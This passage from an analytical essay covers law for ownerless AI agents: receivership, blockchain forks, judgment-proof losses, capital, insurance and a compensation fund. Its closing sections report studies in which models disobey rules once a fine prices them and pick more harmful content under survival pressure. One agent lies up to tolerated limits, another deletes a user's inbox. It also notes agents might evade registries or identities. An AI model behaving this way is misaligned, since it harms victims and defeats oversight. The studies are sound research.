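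Reid and colleagues point out that short expiry dates suit long-running agents badly, because such agents have to keep renewing their credentials. But without a central issuer in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Agents also lack a widely trusted issuer, a gap that Reid and colleagues compare to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the internet's domain-name system to track agents, and whether it needs a national registry.

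Blycha and colleagues are still testing their design in simulations and have not yet written the detailed technical standards. They accept that the design cannot prevent an open model from copying itself onto machines outside the system, and that its benefits depend on how many agents are registered. Reid and colleagues leave the question of what to do about an agent that outlives its principal to legal scholars and lawmakers.

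### Putting a receiver in charge

Someone has to manage an agent's unfinished business. A court can appoint a *receiver*, an independent person who takes charge of property, usually while a lawsuit continues. In England, the High Court can do this whenever it thinks it just and convenient, and American courts have similar powers. An ordinary receiver collects and protects the property, while a *receiver and manager* can also run a business. Both answer to the court, and anyone who obstructs them can be punished for contempt.

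There seems to be no reported case of a receiver taking charge of an AI agent, but a receiver with the agent's keys could probably wind down its contracts in an orderly way. The receiver would first save the agent's records and stop it from taking new business. The receiver might have no other practical way to make sense of the agent's open trades, so could leave it running for a week with a key that only let it close them. The receiver would then deliver what customers had paid for, if there was enough money, and tell the other customers how to claim. Repaying the $12,000 loan would release the $20,000 of ether. After that, the receiver could switch off the agent and its copies.

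Repaying the loan could be a mistake if the receiver doesn't have the agent's key. Many lending programs let anyone repay a loan, but only the borrower's key can withdraw the ether. A receiver who controlled only the exchange account would be spending $12,000 that was available to creditors to protect $20,000 that they could not reach.

The collapse of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a court appointee can do little without the keys to the wallets. The exchange's founder, Gerald Cotten, died in December 2018, apparently the only person with access to its main wallets. A court appointed the accounting firm Ernst & Young to monitor the company. Almost immediately, the company accidentally sent 103 bitcoin to wallets it could not open. Ernst & Young later found that Cotten's wallets had been almost empty for months before his death.

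Cost is another obstacle. A receiver who charged $400 an hour and worked for 100 hours would use up half of an $80,000 fund. English receivers are also personally liable on new contracts they make, though they can normally recover the cost from the property. If the agent kept trading under a receiver's supervision, each trade might count as the receiver's own contract. To make the job workable, the court's order would need to:

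- identify the agent by its wallets, accounts and a fingerprint of its code, and cover its copies and any new wallets;
- require hosts, exchanges, stablecoin issuers and model companies to follow the receiver's instructions and hand over records;
- authorise the receiver to take over keys and passwords and move the money to a safe wallet;
- specify whether the agent may keep running, for which tasks, with what spending limit and until what date;
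- let the receiver complete, renegotiate or abandon unfinished contracts after notifying the people affected;
- require the receiver to shut the agent down on the final date, or immediately if it exceeds its limits, and to preserve its code and records;
- limit the receiver's liability for the agent's trades to the value of the fund, and set the receiver's fees.

### Who may act and who must

A receiver would have the legal power to stop the agent, and a well-drafted court order would also give the receiver a duty to do so. Few of the other frameworks provide both the power and the duty.

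| Framework | Who gets a power to stop the agent | Who has a duty to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Nobody new, though a court can order the responsible person to act | The responsible person, if reasonable care or a statute requires it |
| Veil-piercing | Nobody | Nobody |
| Purpose trust | The trustee, and the enforcer if the deed allows | The trustee, if the deed or the trustee's general duties require it |
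| Bona vacantia | The Crown, over property that passes to it | Nobody |
| Unclaimed property | Nobody | Nobody |
| First possession | Whoever secures the agent | The new owner, who becomes responsible for its conduct |
| Action in rem | The court, if the law lets it seize the software as well as the money | Nobody, until the court makes an order |
| A-corp | The government can revoke the company's key, but the program may continue | Nobody specifically |
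| Human-controlled holding company | The holding company | The holding company, when the agreed grounds for suspension arise |
| Registry with expiring credentials | The registered person can end its authority | Businesses that have agreed to check credentials must refuse it |
| Receivership | The receiver | The receiver, if the order requires it |

Most of these legal powers are useless without a key or a cooperative host. A legislature could give hosts a duty of their own, for example to suspend an agent within 24 hours of a credible report of fraud unless a responsible person came forward. It would also need to protect hosts that acted in good faith. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a failure spreading across several platforms, and the same uncertainty might make a single host hesitate. Competitors might also send false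 reports, and an ownerless agent has nobody to answer them. Quick court review would reduce that risk.

### Changing the blockchain itself

If no key-holder or company can help, the people who run a blockchain can agree to change its record. Blockchains are designed to make this very difficult. Allen and colleagues explain that public blockchains should remain available even if an adversary controls some of the computers that maintain them. The best-known intervention involved The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and raised about $150 million in ether in 2016.

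The fund's code paid out withdrawals before it reduced the investor's balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which left time to respond.

Developers first planned to make the network reject any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped the plan when researchers found that it would let attackers overload the network cheaply. The developers then wrote software that would transfer the ether to a new contract, from which investors could claim refunds. In an online vote weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent supported the change, though holders of less than 6 per cent of all ether took part. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July.

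Investors could recover their ether, but the network split in two. A minority kept the original record, in which the attacker still had the ether, and that blockchain survives as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who held ether before the split had coins on both networks. At first, a payment signed for one network could also work on the other, and some exchanges lost coins as a result. The change also damaged Ethereum's promise that nobody could reverse a settled payment. In 2017 a faulty wallet program froze more than 500,000 ether, and the next year ether holders voted against a rescue.

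The victims of an agent with $80,000 could not expect the network to do this for them. The DAO held roughly 14 per cent of all ether, so a large part of the community had a stake in the outcome. The change also moved only money, so it would not have stopped an agent running on an ordinary server. No court has yet ordered developers to make such a change. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), the English Court of Appeal accepted that Bitcoin's developers might owe a duty to help an owner who had lost access to coins, but the case ended in 2024 without a trial.

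## Who is paid when the losses exceed the fund

Stopping an agent prevents further losses but does not compensate anyone for those it has already caused. Even if a court seized all the agent's money, the victims might have lost more. The prospect of a shortfall also affects how carefully people behave beforehand, because they cannot be made to pay more than they have.

### Why a small fund invites large risks

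*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. For that person, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $30,000 one. Liability therefore gives people with few assets too little reason to be careful or to stay out of a dangerous business.

The same reasoning applies to a business whose trading agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so it is worth spending up to that much on precautions that would remove the risk. But if the business can lose only $3 million, its own expected loss is $300,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more.

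Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the total cost to society as

x + p(x)h,

where x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of care, and h is the size of the harm. A person with assets y who must pay for any harm they cause will instead try to minimise

x + p(x) min(y, h).

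When y is less than h, this second sum counts only part of the harm, so the person takes too little care.

For example, a $250,000 safety filter might cut the trading agent's risk from 10 to 4 per cent. That would reduce the expected loss by $300,000, so the filter is worth buying. But a business with $3 million would save only $180,000 of its own money, so it would do better without the filter.

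Shavell points out that liability for negligence gives a stronger incentive, because someone who takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would regard the filter as proper care, the business will buy it, spending $250,000 to escape an expected liability of $300,000. Hiding money removes that incentive, because if creditors can reach only $2 million of the $3 million, the expected liability falls to $200,000 and the filter again costs more than it saves.

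### One agent and $5 million of losses

An invented case shows how much the victims would receive under each framework. An ownerless agent holds $1.2 million in stablecoins in its own wallet, $0.8 million on an exchange, and $1 million in bitcoin that only the agent can move. It cheats 100 customers, who lose $50,000 each. The comparison assumes that:

- the stablecoin issuer and the exchange can stop the agent from moving the first $2 million, and nobody obtains the bitcoin key;
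- every customer can prove the loss, but none can trace particular coins, so they all rank equally;
- there are no other creditors, and prices do not change.

The amounts in the table leave out legal costs and fees, and the times are rough estimates.

| Framework and further assumption | Who is liable, and for how much | Who comes first | What the victims receive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution or veil-piercing.** The customers find the founder, who owns the fund, is personally liable and has $400,000 in savings | The founder, for $5 million | Nobody; the customers share equally if the founder is bankrupt | $2.4 million | 2 to 5 years |
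| **Purpose trust.** The trustee has title to the fund, acted properly and has at least $3 million of its own | The trustee, for $5 million, unless a statute limits its liability to the fund | The trustee, for its costs | $5 million, or $2 million with the statutory limit | 1 to 3 years |
| **Bona vacantia.** The fund belonged to a dissolved English company, and the customers have the company restored in time | The restored company, for $5 million; the Crown owes nothing | The liquidator, for costs | $2 million, but possibly nothing if the Crown has already disclaimed the fund | 1 to 3 years |
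| **Unclaimed property.** The owner has died, the agent has stopped, and the law covers only the exchange account | The owner's estate, for $5 million if the owner was at fault; the state owes nothing | The heirs, for whom the state holds the money | Nothing automatically; up to $0.8 million with a judgment against the estate | 4 to 6 years |
| **First possession.** A finder secures the $2 million and answers only for the agent's later conduct | Nobody | The finder | Nothing | No payment |
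| **Fund answers in its own name.** A statute lets victims claim without proving human fault | The fund, for $5 million, but only as far as the money goes | The court, for its costs | $2 million | 1 to 2 years |

The customers recover everything only if a trustee has to pay with its own money. Otherwise, they lose at least $2.6 million in total. An A-corp with the same assets would also pay only $2 million. The bitcoin key would add only $1 million.

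A first-possession rule would work better if finders earned a commission instead of keeping the fund. At 15 per cent, the finder would earn $300,000 and the customers would share the remaining $1.7 million.

How much each customer gets also depends on whether the claims are handled separately or together. If each customer sued separately, the first 40 to win could take $50,000 each and leave nothing for the other 60. A liquidator, or a court that waited for all the claims, would pay all 100 customers $20,000 each.

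### Making agents hold capital

One way to close the gap is to require an agent to have enough money before it starts. Pearson explores this idea, modeled on bank regulation, without recommending it. Banks must keep capital so that their own shareholders bear the first losses. Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, would require the responsible party to show financial backing before the agent can hold a wallet, in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do.

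If the law had required a $5 million deposit at a bank, all 100 customers could have recovered in full, even after the owner's death. This is an advantage over the trust, where recovery depends on the trustee's wealth.

The disadvantage of requiring a $5 million deposit is that it ties up a lot of money. An agent that produces $600,000 of benefit is worth running even if its expected harm is $500,000, but its owner may have only $1 million and be unable to make the deposit. Shavell finds that the best minimum is always below the possible harm, because a higher one excludes too many people whose activities are worthwhile. His calculation concerns incentives, and a legislature that cared more about compensation might set a higher minimum. A deposit set at his minimum would not cover the worst losses.

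Pearson adds that a very high capital requirement drives business elsewhere. If American banks had to meet a requirement of 80 per cent, much of their lending would move to less regulated firms. An agent might likewise register in a country with a lower requirement. It could also take on risks that its accounts do not show, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis.

If registration requires capital, an agent with no owner must first earn the money while unregistered, unless somebody lends it. Pearson expects most agents to register eventually because money outside the legal system is harder to use, but by then an agent may have traded for months with nothing set aside for its victims.

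### Posting a stake

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that smart contracts hold an agent's payment until it has done its work. If one agent hired another to run a computation, the contract would release the fee only after receiving cryptographic proof of the result. This protects the customer without a court, whether or not the agent has an owner.

A stake held by a contract works less well when software cannot check the result. The contract can verify a computation, but not whether an investment pitch was honest. Someone would have to decide disputes, and the stake would have to stay locked long enough for customers to discover any fraud. The contract also protects only the people who deal through it, so anyone else the agent harms would need a separate stake.

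Xu suggests that agents with no assets stake their reputation instead. A public score would record how well an agent had performed each kind of task, and a default would lower it. The lower score might warn future customers, but it would not compensate the customer who had lost money. An agent could also start again under a new key, though it would then have no reputation to stake.

### Compulsory insurance

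Insurance can provide $5 million of cover without anyone setting aside $5 million. A fair premium, which just covers the expected claims, would be $500,000 for the business with the 10 per cent risk. Few such businesses would buy it voluntarily. If creditors can reach only $2 million, the business expects to pay $200,000 without insurance, so the other $300,000 of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

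Insurance can also restore the incentive to take care. If the insurer can check that the business has installed the $250,000 filter, the fair premium falls from $500,000 to $200,000, which saves the business more than the filter costs. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays the same and the business has no reason to install the filter. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance works better than a minimum-asset rule when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but may work worse when they cannot.

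AI agents are hard for insurers to observe. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was not easy to reconstruct what the agent had done or why. Premiums are difficult to set because agents leave sparse records and the same agent may behave differently when it faces the same situation twice.

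Insurers also rely on a customer's claims history. Pearson warns that an agent could abandon its legal identity after a claim and come back with a clean record, or learn to do harm in ways its policy does not cover. An insurer could therefore insure only agents that keep detailed logs, run approved software and use a fixed set of wallets.

If the owner died, the insurance policy would continue until the premiums stopped. Until then the insurer's own money would be at risk, so it would have a reason to watch the agent. Few of the other frameworks give anyone such a reason. Pearson suggests making insurance a condition of buying computing power. If hosts also had to suspend an agent when its policy lapsed, the agent could not easily keep running uninsured.

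### Paying for agents that never register

An unregistered agent would have no deposit or insurance policy. British road law deals with a similar problem when a driver hits someone and disappears. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which motor insurers fund, acts as the insurer of last resort under agreements with the government (Department for Transport, *Review of the uninsured and untraced drivers' agreements*, 2013).

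Under MIB's *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), a victim doesn't have to find the driver. MIB investigates at its own expense and considers whether the driver would probably have been liable if identified. If so, it generally pays an injured victim what a court would have awarded. According to MIB's guidance, the scheme also applies when the named driver does not exist or gave false details, which is similar to the situation where an AI agent's registered owner is fictitious.

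The money comes mainly from insured drivers, whose insurers pay a levy of £533.1 million for 2026, according to MIB's *Business Plan 2026*. MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* records that the bureau paid more than £400 million in 2024 and settled the claims of over 34,000 victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. It recovered only £17.8 million, from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts. MIB also wants the right to recover its costs from manufacturers when a fault in a self-driving vehicle causes a crash, so that ordinary motorists do not pay for technology failures.

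A similar fund for agents could collect its levy from the owners of registered agents. If 10,000 owners shared the $3 million shortfall in the worked case, each would pay $300. But careful owners would be paying for agents that had avoided the rules, and a large levy would give those owners a reason to avoid registration too.

It would be better to charge hosting companies, exchanges and stablecoin issuers, because they would pass the cost on to all their customers, including unregistered agents. A host could pay a lower rate if its customers caused fewer claims, which would encourage it to check who was renting its servers.

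The fund could not copy MIB's rules unchanged, because they would give the 100 customers nothing. MIB pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if somebody has received an award for a significant injury in the same event. A significant injury means death, at least two nights in hospital or at least three outpatient sessions. MIB also deducts £400 from each claim and caps the total for each event. Limits like these discourage fraud by people who damage their own car and blame a driver who vanished.

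A fund for agents would attract the same kind of fraud. Someone could release an anonymous agent, have it pretend to cheat an accomplice, and split the compensation with them. The fund could require blockchain records of each loss and limit how much it paid each person. With a limit of $25,000, each customer in the worked case would receive $20,000 from the agent's money and $25,000 from the fund, and would still lose $5,000.

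Two of MIB's other rules would work well for a fund for agents. MIB does not pay what a victim can recover elsewhere, so victims would be paid from the agent's own money first. It can also make victims transfer their unpaid judgments to it, which would let the fund claim the bitcoin if somebody later found the key. But the test of liability would need to change, because there may be no human at fault behind an agent. The fund could ask whether a person who had done the same thing would have been liable.

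The cost would be much harder to predict than for cars. MIB received 14,712 new hit-and-run claims in 2024, only 2 per cent fewer than the year before. Road accidents mostly happen independently, but thousands of agents may run the same model, and one flaw could make them all fail in the same week. If 1,000 agents each caused a $3 million shortfall, the fund would need $3 billion. It would probably have to limit its total payments or rely on the government in extreme cases.

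### Whether an agent cares about losing money

Shavell's argument assumes that whoever decides how much care to take wants to keep their money. That is reasonable for a human owner, but an ownerless agent makes this decision itself and may not want to keep its money. *How to Count AIs* argues that competent agents respond to liability and asset seizure if they know about these consequences and the consequences affect their goals. Its authors built an interactive simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as the legal consequences change.

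Pearson is less certain that fines would deter agents. Most agents will probably want money, but an agent could rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines. The program that loses the money may also not be the one that made the decision, which Pearson calls "the incidence problem". Xu doubts that agents want money at all, writing that machines have "no autonomous drive for survival or prosperity".

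Experiments suggest that many models respond to financial consequences, though not always in the way a legislature would want. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the job of choosing a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When they added a $2,400 fine but said an audit was unlikely, it obeyed 34 per cent of the time. With a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, it always obeyed.

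The small fine seems to have acted as a price for disobeying the command. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where more parents arrived late after the centres began fining them for it. Five of the twelve models still obeyed the command every time, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials. The company would have paid the fine, not the agent out of its own money.

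This result is worrying where agents cannot pay what they owe. An agent with $2 million that a court can reach loses no more from a $5 million judgment than from a $2 million one, and its expected loss is smaller still if it is unlikely to be caught. The larger judgment could therefore have the same effect as the small fine. Publicity might help, since Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under a weakly enforced rule rose from 8 to 92 per cent when Okamoto and colleagues told it that a similar company had been fined.

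Threatening an agent's survival may make it behave worse. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post in a simulated market, where they earned points for popularity. When the models had to reach a target to stay in the market, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 per cent. The models kept choosing harmful memes at a high rate even after moderators removed some of the harmful posts.

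The threat in that experiment was for low earnings, not harmful conduct, so the experiment does not show that fines are useless. It does suggest what might happen if a fine left an agent almost unable to pay for its server, because the agent would then be close to elimination and have very little left to lose.

Evidence on other kinds of penalty is mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When players could punish one another, humans' contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while AI agents' contributions fell slightly, whatever the size of the model.

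*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a simulated marketplace in which AI merchants could lie about their products and complaints lowered a merchant's reputation. One merchant was instructed to lie as much as the rules would tolerate. When the penalty grew with every excess complaint, the merchant got away with about half as much lying as when penalties began only after complaints crossed a threshold. It misjudged the limit and kept lying, so the penalty worked mainly by damaging its reputation, not by making it honest. The method also fails when genuine complaints look like random noise.

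None of these experiments gave an agent money of its own that a court could take, so the central claim remains untested, but compensation does not depend on it. As Pearson observes, checking that an agent has enough money and that a court can reach it is much easier than finding out what the agent wants. A legislature should therefore base deposits and insurance on what victims are likely to lose, and not lower them in the hope that the agent will be careful. It should also require hosts to suspend an agent whose deposit falls below the minimum, instead of letting it try to clear its debts by trading with money that its victims may need.
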